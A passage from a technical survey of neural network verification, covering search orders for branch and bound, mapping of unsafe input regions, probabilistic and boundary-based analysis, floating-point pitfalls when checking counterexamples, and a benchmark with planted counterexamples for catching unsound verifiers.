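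As the formula is written, depth barely affects the score in a large network. With λ = 0.5, the setting both papers use, and 6,244 ReLUs, each further split adds only 0.00008, so the bound determines the result of nearly every comparison. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that the average speed-up on a network of this size varied between 3.4 and 4.7 as they changed λ, and was highest at 0.5. They tested a small sample of problems, so 0.5 may have come out best partly by chance.

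### Avoiding a search that is too greedy

Always following the highest score can trap the tool in a part of the tree that looks suspicious but contains no violation. ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to spread its effort. At each fork it moves to the child with the higher value of

R(child) + c · √(2 · ln(N_parent) / N_child)

where R is the highest score found below the child, N_parent and N_child count the subproblems examined in each subtree, and c is a constant, here 0.2, unrelated to the constant in the small network. Suppose a subtree has 21 nodes. One child accounts for 17 of them and has R = 0.60, and the other accounts for 3 and has R = 0.50. Their values are 0.72 and 0.78, so ABONN moves to the less explored child despite its lower score.

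Oliva has a greedy version, which always takes the higher score, and a version based on simulated annealing, which makes more random choices early in the run. At each fork the annealing version calculates

q = exp(−(difference between the two scores) / T)

With probability q, Oliva picks a child at random, and otherwise it picks the higher-scoring one. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1 percent each round. If the scores are 0.60 and 0.50, Oliva picks the lower-scoring child about 45 percent of the time at the start. After 300 rounds, T is about 0.05 and it does so less than 7 percent of the time.

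Both papers used two classifiers for MNIST digits and three for CIFAR-10 photographs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems each method solved, by proof or by counterexample. "Breadth-first" is ordinary branch and bound, to which the new method adds its ordering.

| Test | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, MNIST | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
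| ABONN, CIFAR-10 | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |
| Oliva (greedy), MNIST | 178 | 161 | 131 | 162 |
| Oliva (greedy), CIFAR-10 | 512 | 115 | 176 | 377 |

The new search orders gave large gains on CIFAR-10 and almost none on MNIST. The greedy version of Oliva was up to 81 times faster than breadth-first search, but its median speed-up was 2.2 times. It solved 539 problems, and the annealing version solved 510. Rerunning the annealing version with different random choices sometimes found a violation that ABONN had missed, but repeated runs take more total time.

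As expected, most of the speed-up came from violated properties. On properties that held, Oliva took about as long as breadth-first search. ABONN was also faster at proofs on one CIFAR-10 network, which surprised Fukuda and colleagues. They suspect that the new order led the tool to split on better ReLUs.

The choice of problems favoured methods that improve branch and bound. Fukuda and colleagues picked problems that were neither too easy nor too hard, judging by the size of the breadth-first tree. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the allowed pixel change for each image until the breadth-first tree had more than one node. This removes problems that the first bound settles, but not those with violations that a quick attack would find.

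Zhang and colleagues say they ran α,β-CROWN with its "default branch-and-bound settings", which doesn't establish whether its initial attack was on. They started another verifier, NeuralSAT, with a random attack, and it solved 343 of the 690 problems, far fewer than Oliva. Oliva's lead is therefore less likely to have come only from violations that any attack would find, but a random attack is weaker than PGD from many starting points. The tests also ran on eight CPU cores, without the GPU that gives α,β-CROWN much of its speed.

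### Skipping subproblems along a path

Changing the order in which subproblems are explored doesn't reduce the number of bounds a full proof needs. BMiner, which Ren and colleagues published in July 2026, tries to reduce that number by skipping subproblems. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound after every split to find the verdict boundary, the depth on each path at which subproblems change from unproven to proven. An unproven result only means that the tool must keep splitting.

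If the bound rises at every step, the tool can jump ahead and then narrow down the depth at which the bound becomes positive. But α,β-CROWN's bounds don't always rise, because it optimises the slopes of its lower lines again for each subproblem and may end up with a worse set. Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens on five networks:

| Network | Steps where the bound did not fall | Paths with no fall at all | Falls recovered at the next step |
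|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 99.8% | 98.1% | 69.1% |
| MNIST, four layers | 96.6% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 99.7% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 99.8% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The four-layer MNIST network looks much worse when measured by paths than by steps, because a single fall spoils the whole path, and one near the root spoils every path below it. Even if falls were independent, a 3.4 percent chance of a fall at each step would spoil about 29 percent of ten-step paths.

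A fall can make the search go deeper than necessary, which wastes time, but it can't cause a false proof because BMiner accepts a subproblem only when its bound is positive.

### Exponential and gradient-guided search

BMiner's simpler version uses exponential search. From an unproven subproblem, it tests the bound after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 further splits, and so on, until one is positive. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the deepest unproven depth and the shallowest proven depth found so far. If the boundary is at depth 13, the search tests depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then 12, 14 and 13. It computes nine bounds, compared with 14 for testing every depth in order. On short paths, exponential search can need more bounds than the step-by-step search. For a boundary at depth 3, it tests five depths (0, 1, 2, 4 and 3) instead of four.

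The gradient-guided version estimates the boundary from how fast the bound has risen since the root. This gradient is the change in the bound per split, not the slope of the margin that PGD uses. If the root's bound is p_0 and the bound at depth t is p, a straight line through the two reaches 0 at depth

t · p_0 / (p_0 − p)

With a bound of −2 at the root and −1.5 at depth 4, the estimated boundary depth is 16. If the bound at depth 16 is 0.5, the new estimate is 12.8, so BMiner tests depth 13. If that bound is still negative, the boundary lies between 13 and 16, and at most two more tests locate it.

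To jump 12 splits ahead, BMiner has to choose 12 ReLUs at once. It takes those with the highest scores at the current subproblem, while ordinary branch and bound recalculates the scores after each split. BMiner's later choices may therefore be worse, which could make the tree larger.

Skipping can reduce the number of bounds computed by at most about half if the splits stay the same. After BMiner has proven one subproblem at depth 13, it still has to deal with the opposite side of each of the 13 splits. A tree that ends in 100 proven subproblems has 99 unproven ones above them. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound for all 199, and a skipping method that makes the same splits needs at least 100.

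The measured savings are consistent with this limit. Compared with α,β-CROWN, the gradient-guided version reduced the average time by 29 percent on the smallest network and by 17 or 18 percent on the other four. Results on individual problems ranged from a saving of 44.7 percent to a slowdown of 16.7 percent, which happens when the estimate is too deep and the search has to return to a shallower depth. Exponential search saved only about 4 percent on average.

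Most of the benefit comes from a few long paths. On the Deep and Wide networks, the gradient-guided version took about as long as step-by-step search on the median path, although it was more than five times faster on some paths. In one problem that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the gradient-guided version computed an average of 6.3 bounds on paths of 16 to 40 splits, compared with 11.2 for exponential search. But only 8 of the 104 paths were that long, and exponential search computed fewer bounds on the shortest paths. Both versions computed about 720 bounds in total, so these counts alone don't explain why the gradient-guided version was faster on that problem.

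These tests, too, ran on eight processor cores, and Ren and colleagues leave graphics processors to future work. Each jump depends on the result of the previous one, whereas ordinary branch and bound can process many subproblems at once. The method may therefore save less time on graphics processors, which α,β-CROWN normally uses.

### Violations and proofs on the same 500 problems

Ren and colleagues also compared BMiner with Oliva and α,β-CROWN on 100 problems for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Adding up the five networks gives these totals:

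| Tool | Violations found | Properties proven | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 44 | 284 | 172 |
| α,β-CROWN | 7 | 364 | 129 |
| BMiner, exponential | 8 | 366 | 126 |
| BMiner, gradient-guided | 12 | 373 | 115 |

Oliva found more than six times as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved 80 fewer properties. Looser or slower bounds could explain the shortfall, since Oliva uses a different bounding method. Searching for violations first may not be the cause, because in the developers' own tests it barely changed the time for proofs.

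The violation counts are also hard to interpret. At least 44 of the properties are false, so α,β-CROWN missed at least 37 violations. Ren and colleagues don't say whether they left on its initial PGD attack. If they did, Oliva found dozens of violations that PGD had missed, which would be strong evidence for Oliva's ordering. If they turned it off, a few seconds of PGD might have found many of those violations. Running PGD on the 44 problems would show how many it can find.

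BMiner's procedure may also be slow to detect violations. As Ren and colleagues describe it, it reports one only when the bound is still negative after every ReLU on a path has been split. Oliva runs the real network on a candidate from each subproblem, so it can stop much earlier.

The paper doesn't explain how the 500 problems were chosen either, and the choice can change which tool solves more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the greedy version of Oliva solved 539 of 690 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 307. In Ren and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN solved 371 of 500 and Oliva solved 328. Both papers used the same five network architectures and time limit, and they share three authors.

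The most reliable comparison is between BMiner and α,β-CROWN, because both use the same rule for scoring ReLUs. In that comparison, the gradient-guided version produced nine more proofs and found five more violations, a modest gain, and had a shorter average time. Skipping along a path and choosing which path to visit first are separate changes, so a tool could use both. Ren and colleagues name the order of paths as future work.

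## Mapping the unsafe region and analysing only the edge of the input set

One counterexample refutes a property, but an engineer who has to repair the network or estimate its risk needs to know how much of the input set violates it. If the violations fill a thousandth of the set, a backup system could handle those inputs, but if they fill a third, the network probably needs retraining. Bounding methods can help measure this because they can prove a box of inputs entirely safe or, if its highest margin is negative, entirely unsafe.

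In the small network with c = 1.4, linear bounds have already proven that the half of the square with x1 at most 0 is safe. On the box with x1 from 0.75 to 1 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5, both ReLUs are active everywhere, so the bounds are exact. The margin there is 1.4 − 2·x1, which is at most −0.1, so every point in the box is a counterexample. The box covers 6.25 percent of the square, so the unsafe share lies between 6.25 and 50 percent. The exact value is 17.25 percent.

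Checking more boxes narrows the range. The box with x1 from 0 to 0.5 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5 has a lowest margin of 0.067, so it is safe too, and the upper limit falls to 37.5 percent. A box that the decision boundary crosses stays undecided however small it is, so the upper and lower limits never meet.

Random sampling takes much less computation, but its result is uncertain, unlike the limits from the boxes. With 1,000 random points, the estimate would be within about 2.3 percentage points of 17.25 percent in 95 percent of runs.

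### From area to probability

The unsafe share of the input set equals the risk only if all inputs are equally likely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, bound the probability of a safe output when the inputs follow a normal distribution. For independent inputs, the probability of a box is the product of one factor per input:

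P(a ≤ x ≤ b) = ½ · [erf((b − μ)/(√2·σ)) − erf((a − μ)/(√2·σ))]

Here μ is the input's mean, σ is its standard deviation and erf is the error function, which is available in standard mathematical libraries. If the boxes overlap only at their edges, their probabilities add up, and the probability of a safe output lies between

- L = the total probability of the safe boxes, and
- U = 1 − the total probability of the unsafe boxes.

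Suppose both inputs of the small network have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. The unsafe box then has a probability of 0.13 percent, because values of x1 above 0.75 are rare. The two safe regions together have a probability of 95.5 percent, so the probability of a violation lies between 0.13 and 4.5 percent. The true value is about 0.25 percent. The second safe region lowers the upper limit by about 46 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when measured by area, so it makes sense to examine the most probable boxes first.

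### Cutting boxes near the decision boundary

Halving boxes at fixed positions wastes cuts in places that are far from the decision boundary. Li and colleagues use samples to decide where to cut:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Draw points in it, partly from the input distribution and partly uniformly, and run the network on them.
3. If both safe and unsafe points turn up, draw more and mostly keep those whose outputs are close to the edge of the unsafe set.
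4. Fit a regression tree to the points. The tree cuts the box along one input at a time, and its leaves are smaller boxes.
5. Compute linear bounds with CROWN on every leaf and mark it safe, unsafe or undecided.
6. Repeat until the undecided boxes have a total probability below a chosen threshold.

The tree splits the samples so that the values within each side are as similar as possible. Suppose four samples from the small network have x1 = 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and x2 close to 0, so their margins are 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.4. A cut between 0.6 and 0.8 reduces this sum to 0.04, and a cut between 0.5 and 0.6 only to 0.19. The tree therefore cuts between 0.6 and 0.8, and a cut halfway between them falls exactly on the boundary, x1 = 0.7. Li and colleagues also divide the sum by a power of the samples' spread along the input, which discourages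 thin slices.

The samples only affect where the cuts go. CROWN determines which boxes are safe or unsafe, so poorly placed samples waste time but can't make the final range wrong.

Li and colleagues tested the method on nine ACAS Xu networks. They compared it with ProbStar, which follows the linear pieces of a ReLU network exactly and adds up their probabilities. The table shows four of the nine, with the range for the probability of a safe output and the time with parallel computing:

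| Network | Boundary-aware cuts | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.9847 to 1.0000 | 47 s | 0.9337 to 0.9972 | 316 s |
| 2-2 | 0.9241 to 0.9916 | 241 s | 0.8925 to 0.9804 | 430 s |
| 3-1 | 0.9233 to 0.9721 | 190 s | 0.9139 to 0.9695 | 274 s |
| 5-3 | 0.9734 to 1.0000 | 81 s | 0.9540 to 1.0000 | 145 s |

The new method gave a narrower range in less time on all nine networks. Its parallel version ran on a graphics processor, which ProbStar can't use, but the method was still 2.3 to 23 times faster without parallel computing. Ordinary branch and bound, which halved the longest side of each box, didn't finish within two hours on any of the networks.

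ProbStar was better at proving that violations exist. Its upper limit on the probability of safety was lower on eight of the nine networks, so it confirmed a larger unsafe region. On network 1-6, it proved that the probability of a violation is at least 0.28 percent, while the new method confirmed no unsafe region large enough to show in the result. Both ranges are valid, so an engineer can take their overlap, which is 0.9847 to 0.9972 for this network.

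The advantage on network 1-6 is also the least reliable, because Li and colleagues chose the method's settings by trying 250 combinations on that network. The best combination drew every point from the input distribution and none uniformly, so the mixed sampling in step 2 didn't help there.

These probabilities may not describe the risk of violating property 2 as Katz and colleagues published it. Li and colleagues call an output unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. This matches property 2 only if the signs of the scores are reversed, as they are in the MathWorks guide.

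The ranges are this wide because the tool stopped early, ignoring every box with a probability below 10⁻⁵. On network 3-7, at least 7,600 such boxes together left a probability of 0.076 undecided. The problem is worse with more inputs. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the range was between 0.08 and 0.65 wide, depending on the network and property. A range 0.65 wide gives little information about the risk, although ProbStar's was even wider, at 0.72.

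Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, instead pass the probabilities themselves through the layers. In their simplest example, the abstract domain records only whether a value is negative, zero or positive. Two inputs each take whole-number values from −3 to 3 with equal probability. The method spreads the probability of each sign evenly over the values with that sign, applies the layer, and adds up the results by sign. For ReLU(x1 + x2), it correctly gives 0 with probability 4/7 and a positive value with probability 3/7.

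It is correct because the inputs were spread evenly. If each input were instead −3 or 1 with equal probability, the sum would be positive only when both were 1, which has probability 1/4. The method would still spread the probabilities evenly and give 5/12. It can overestimate or underestimate the probability, so the result is an estimate and not a bound. Zhang and Wiklicky present it as an average-case analysis, in contrast to the worst-case analysis of ordinary abstract domains.

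They also applied it to a digit classifier, dividing each image into 16 blocks that are either all dark or all bright. This leaves 65,536 possible images, few of which look like handwriting. They report, for example, that a bright top-left corner makes the network more likely to classify an image as a 3, but they don't measure how far the estimates are from the true probabilities.

### Listing the unsafe pieces exactly

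Boxes fit a slanted boundary poorly, but when the safety conditions are linear, the unsafe region of a ReLU network consists of flat-sided pieces that a tool can describe exactly. The tool starts from one counterexample and fixes every ReLU in the state it has there. The network is then linear, so the conditions for a violation define the whole piece containing that counterexample.

In the small network with c = 1.4, both ReLUs are active at the counterexample (0.9, 0). The piece around it consists of all points with x1 above 0.7 and |x2| at most x1, which is 12.75 percent of the square. The tool excludes this piece and searches again. It finds one piece in the top triangle and one in the bottom triangle, each covering 2.25 percent of the square, and then finds no more. The three pieces add up to 17.25 percent, the exact unsafe share.

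*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) applies this idea to networks that control vehicles. Each action a controller takes changes its next input, so showing that one output is safe doesn't show that the vehicle will never crash. The approach starts from an existing proof that certain actions keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. This guarantee also holds for the network if it outputs one of those actions in every state the proof covers.

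This requirement is a specification for the network alone, but it usually contains squares and products. A braking distance, for example, grows with the square of the speed, and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which works as follows:

1. Enclose each curved condition between straight-line approximations above and below it.
2. Divide the input space into regions, each with its own list of linear conditions for a violation.
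3. Run an ordinary verifier on each region. Their implementation uses nnenum.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, extend it to the whole piece on which the network is linear.
5. Use a solver that handles polynomials to check whether any point in the piece violates the original, curved condition. If none does, the counterexample was spurious.
6. Exclude the piece and continue until none are left.

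Step 5 makes the method complete. The solver can handle this step because the network is a linear formula within the piece, leaving only the controller's few inputs as unknowns. Step 2 keeps the number of problems manageable. For aircraft collision avoidance, a simple rewriting of the specification could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produces about 19,000.

The main test used networks that issue climb and descend instructions to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 ReLUs, and there is a separate network for each previous instruction. The analysis covered every allowed input for which the other aircraft is in level flight, with a possible collision 6 to 40 seconds away:

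| Previous instruction | Result | Unsafe pieces | First found after | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | – | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | none | – | 0.28 h |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 2 min | 5.45 h |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5 min | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 58 min | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 22 min | 4.89 h |
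| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 83 min | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 32 min | 4.45 h |

In one violation, the network's instruction to an aircraft changed from climb to descend. Six seconds later, the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft, which counts as a near collision.

The network with 49,428 pieces isn't necessarily more dangerous than the one with 5,259, because pieces differ in size and a network with more creases near its unsafe region has more pieces. To compare the networks' risk, an engineer would have to add up the volumes or probabilities of each network's pieces.

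The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check in step 5 because the linear approximation alone produced spurious counterexamples. Both safe results are also limited in scope. They exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with the other aircraft climbing or descending found violations in these two networks too.

Teuber and colleagues suggest using the list of pieces for retraining or for building a fallback controller. The fallback controller would take over whenever the current state lies in one of the pieces, which can be checked with a few linear inequalities and the original condition. They also trained a controller to steer a zeppelin in wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. The list of pieces includes all of those gusts, whereas a probability estimate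 would have given them little weight.

### Grading how bad a violation is

Violations also differ in severity. A robot that mistakes a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign will halt unnecessarily, but mistaking the "yield" sign for a 50 mph speed limit may cause an accident. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) arranges the outputs in nested categories, from fully safe to tolerable to unacceptable, and finds the strictest category that contains all the network's outputs.

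The calculation starts from the range of each score. It discards any label whose highest score is no higher than another label's lowest score, since the discarded label can never win. If all the remaining labels are safe, the network is safe. If some are only tolerable, Marzari and colleagues call the network "abstract safe".

In their example, labels 2, 3 and 5 are safe, label 1 is tolerable and label 4 is unacceptable. The table shows the score ranges for two input sets:

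| Label | Third input from 0.8 to 1 | Third input from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tolerable) | 2.3 to 7.4 | 0.8 to 7.4 |
| 2 (safe) | 7.8 to 14.7 | 3.5 to 15.5 |
| 3 (safe) | 5.4 to 6.62 | 3.4 to 6.7 |
| 4 (unacceptable) | −11 to −5.2 | −11 to −0.5 |
| 5 (safe) | 7.8 to 17.4 | 3.2 to 18.2 |

On the smaller set, only labels 2 and 5 can win, so the network is safe. On the larger set, the bounds rule out only label 4. An ordinary check for safe labels would be inconclusive here and would have to split the input set, but the graded check already proves that the worst outcome can't happen. Marzari and colleagues mapped the larger set and found a small part of it where label 1 does win.

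They also graded 50 CIFAR-10 images with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The intermediate categories put similar classes together, such as cats and dogs, and the broadest ones only separate animals from vehicles. These are the results when each pixel could change by 2/255:

| Accepted answers | Safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact class | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
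| Intermediate category | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

Fewer timeouts occur because each level is an ordinary specification that accepts more outputs, which makes it easier to prove. The reduction is useful only if the categories reflect which mistakes are dangerous. In this test, the horse belongs to both the mammal and land vehicle categories, so mistaking a horse for a car counts as tolerable.

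For a simulated robot that follows a person, the grades distinguished attacks that a yes-or-no check would have treated alike. When the person walked towards the robot, a bright patch or slight noise in the camera image led to tolerable speeds, while simulated sensor damage led to unsafe ones. But the damaged patch covered four times the area of the bright one, so this comparison doesn't show that sensor damage is worse than a bright patch of the same size.

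A grade applies to the whole input set, so the set gets a worse grade even if only one input in a million reaches a worse category. Measuring how much of the set falls into each grade requires mapping the regions again, and Marzari and colleagues note that doing this exactly is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3SAT problem, whereas ordinary verification only has to determine whether a counterexample exists.

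### When bounding the edge is enough

For some networks, a tool can skip the interior of the input set. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, consider networks that are homeomorphisms on the input set, meaning that they are continuous and one-to-one and have a continuous inverse. Such a network maps the edge of the input set onto the edge of the output set, and the interior onto the interior.

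They prove that if all outputs from the edge lie in the safe set, so do all other outputs. A tool therefore only has to bound the outputs from the edge, using boxes, zonotopes or any other sound method. A search for counterexamples can also stay on the edge, because if such a network violates the property anywhere, it also violates it somewhere on the edge.

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows why the one-to-one condition matters. On the interval from −1 to 1, the edge consists of the two endpoints, and both give the output 1. If the safe outputs are those from 0.5 to 1.5, the edge passes the check, but x = 0 gives the unsafe output 0. The network isn't one-to-one because x and −x give the same output. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so it is one-to-one, and all its outputs on the interval lie between the endpoint outputs, −1 and 1.

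For the theorem, Liang and colleagues also require the safe set to be simply connected, which means that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. This is enough in two dimensions, where it rules out holes, but not in three or more. For example, suppose the safe outputs are the points in three-dimensional space at a distance of 1 to 3 from the origin. They form a hollow ball, which is simply connected. If the inputs form a ball of radius 2 centred on the origin and the network returns them unchanged, every input on the edge gives a safe output, but the input at the centre gives an unsafe one. The safe set must therefore also have no enclosed cavity. The experiments use boxes, which satisfy this condition.

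### How much work the edge saves

If a tool divides each side of an n-dimensional input box into k parts, the whole box has k^n pieces and its edge has 2n·k^(n−1). The edge has fewer pieces than the whole box only if k is greater than 2n. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, n is 2 and k is 100, so the tool analyses 400 pieces instead of 10,000. For a 784-pixel image, k would have to exceed 1,568, which would create more pieces than any tool could analyse, so the method saves work only on problems with few inputs.

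The tool must first establish that the network doesn't fold. Some architectures guarantee this. For other smooth networks, Liang and colleagues compute the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and use intervals to check that it is never 0 on the input set. The test requires the network to have as many outputs as inputs. It doesn't work for ReLU networks because their slopes are undefined where their linear pieces meet.

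A non-zero determinant proves less than Liang and colleagues claim. It rules out folding near each point, but two distant points can still have the same output, as when a long strip winds around a ring and overlaps itself. Their safety conclusion still holds, because a network with a non-zero determinant maps interior points of the input set to interior points of the output set. Such a function is an open map, and they name open maps as a topic for future work.

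If the network folds in some places, the tool can leave out a part A of the interior where the network doesn't fold. A second theorem shows that the outputs from A are safe if A doesn't touch the edge of the input set and every output from the rest of the set is safe. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is one-to-one between 0.1 and 0.9, so the tool could skip that stretch. It would still have to check the rest of the interval, including x = 0, where the output is lowest.

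The experiments compared the two approaches on networks with few inputs. The neural ODE in the table is a network that defines a differential equation and outputs the state at a later time. It is one-to-one because different solutions never meet.

| Network | Edge or reduced set | Whole input set |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, 2 inputs | 16 pieces, 221 s | 49 pieces, 671 s |
| Invertible sigmoid network, 2 inputs | 20 pieces, 0.062 s | 64 pieces, 0.741 s |
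| Non-invertible sigmoid network, 2 inputs | interior square left out, 0.046 s | 4 pieces, 0.052 s |

Analysing only the edge of the input set cut the time by 67 percent on the first network and 92 percent on the second. On the third, the tool left out 56 percent of the input set but cut the time by only 12 percent.

Finding the part to leave out also takes computation. For another network that folds, Liang and colleagues divided the input set into 40,000 cells and computed the determinant on each. They then needed bounds on only 9,071 cells, so 40,000 determinant calculations avoided about 31,000 bound calculations. This saves time only if a determinant takes less time to compute than a bound, or if the tool can reuse the result to check several properties of the same network.

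## Checking a counterexample or a proof

A bug or a rounding error can make a verifier report a violation that doesn't exist or output a proof of a property that doesn't hold. Anyone can check a violation by running the network once on the input that supposedly causes it. A false proof is harder to detect because it comes with no input to test. It can also do more harm, since engineers may rely on it and deploy an unsafe network.

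### Rerunning a counterexample

A counterexample needs four checks:

1. Run the deployed network on the exact input the tool returned, and ignore the outputs the tool reported.
2. Compare every coordinate of the input with its limits in the specification, with no allowance for rounding.
3. Compute the margin from the new outputs, and check whether the specification counts a margin of 0 as a violation.
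4. Record the input with all its digits, the margin, the number format, the software versions and the hardware.

The second check matters because a tool may accept an input slightly outside the allowed set. With c = 2, the small network's property holds on the whole square, but at (1.000001, 0) the margin is −0.000002. A tool that lets coordinates exceed their limits by a millionth would report a violation of a true property.

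The verification competition also recomputes the outputs from the submitted inputs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers discarded all submitted outputs because some tools left them out or gave outputs that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, the program the organisers use to run the networks.

### Rounding near the decision boundary

Floating-point formats can represent only some numbers. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. With c = 1.4, the input (0.70000001, 0) has a margin of −0.00000002 in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.70000001 and 0.7 round to the same number, so the margin is 0 and the violation disappears. The next larger 32-bit number is about 0.70000005, where the margin is about −0.00000012.

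Rounding can also create a violation. With c = 2, the property holds in exact arithmetic. At (1, 0.00000007), 32-bit rounding turns the two ReLU outputs into about 1.00000012 and 0.99999994. Subtracting them from 2 one at a time gives a margin of −0.00000006. Adding them first gives a sum that rounds to 2, so the margin is 0. Two programs can therefore reach different verdicts on the same network, with the same input and number format, because they do the arithmetic in a different order.

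A search can avoid most of these cases by continuing after it finds the first negative margin. The gradient search that reached (0.8, 0.1) with a margin of −0.2 could take one more step to the right edge, where the margin is −0.6 and rounding errors of this size can't change the sign. Continuing the search doesn't help if every violation is tiny. With c = 1.99999999, the lowest margin is −0.00000001, but a 32-bit network stores c as 2.

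A proof has the same weakness when its margin is smaller than the possible rounding error. PyRAT's developers say its bounds account for floating-point rounding.

### Tolerance in the verification competition

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier competitions. They scored the results twice, once with zero tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of a violation. The table shows the number of answers they counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample, and the number of properties they counted as proven:

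| Tool | Errors, zero tolerance | Errors, small tolerance | Proven, zero tolerance | Proven, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

The other two tools, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, had no errors under either rule.

The tolerance changes the count because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They treat a property as violated if any tool produces a valid counterexample, and mark as incorrect every claim that the property holds. A tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, so it overturns more proofs. For each tool in the table, errors rose by the same number as proven properties fell. The number of violations credited to each tool stayed the same, which suggests that borderline counterexamples earned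 credit under both rules but could overturn a proof only under the tolerant one.

An overturned proof may still be correct. With c = 2.0000005, the small network's lowest margin is 0.0000005, so the property holds. But the tolerant rule would accept (1, 0) as a counterexample and penalise every tool that proved the property.

SobolBox is different because it infers from a sample of outputs that a property holds. The other four tools had 51 additional errors between them, so no other tool had claimed a proof on at least 331 of SobolBox's 382 additional errors. SobolBox was therefore probably wrong on most of them.

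Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must lie in the allowed set with no tolerance, and the organisers compute the outputs on a CPU with fixed software versions. If the outputs exactly meet the conditions for a violation, the counterexample can overturn other tools' proofs. A counterexample that meets those conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still gets the tool full points but does not overturn those proofs.

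This rule protects correct proofs, but two contradictory answers can both earn full points. With c = 2.00005, one tool could prove the property and another could submit (1, 0) as a counterexample, where the margin is 0.00005. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds, so its result on a borderline input may differ from the exact one.

### Planting counterexamples to catch false proofs

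Comparing tools can't expose a false proof if none of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proven, and no participant found a violation. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) give this example in *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark in which many properties are false and the counterexamples are known in advance.

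Most verifiers attack the network before they attempt a proof, so an easy counterexample would never test the proof method. Zhou and colleagues therefore train networks to hide the counterexamples:

1. Take a set of inputs with labels and choose an ε. For half of the inputs, pick a random point within ε and a random wrong label for it.
2. Train the network to give the wrong label at each planted point, but only by a small lead.
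3. At the same time, attack the network around every input and train it to give the correct label at the points the attack finds.
4. After training, run a stronger attack and discard every case where it finds a counterexample, along with any planted point that the network labels correctly.

The second step uses the loss max(0, lead of the correct label + λ), where λ is the target lead for the wrong label. If λ is 0.1 and the correct label leads by 0.3, the loss is 0.4. Once the wrong label leads by 0.1, the loss is 0 and training stops increasing that lead. Zhou and colleagues found that a larger λ made the counterexamples easier for attacks to find.

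The second and third steps conflict because one creates an error in a region where the other removes errors. Training on only the newest attack points tended to undo progress on earlier ones, so the method also keeps the points from the most recent rounds. The benchmark keeps inputs without a planted counterexample so that developers can't assume every property is false.

The resulting benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. In each case, the property is false but a strong attack finds no counterexample. The networks include fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

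An unsound tool can pass this test, for example by running out of time on every hard case. The benchmark covers only robustness, so it may miss bugs that appear with other properties.

A developer can also look for errors in the bounds. ACT, which took part in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values fall within its computed bounds. In the small network, x1 + x2 equals 2 at (1, 1), so an upper bound of 1.9 on that sum must be wrong. This check can find an error even when the property holds.

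### Building networks that are robust by design

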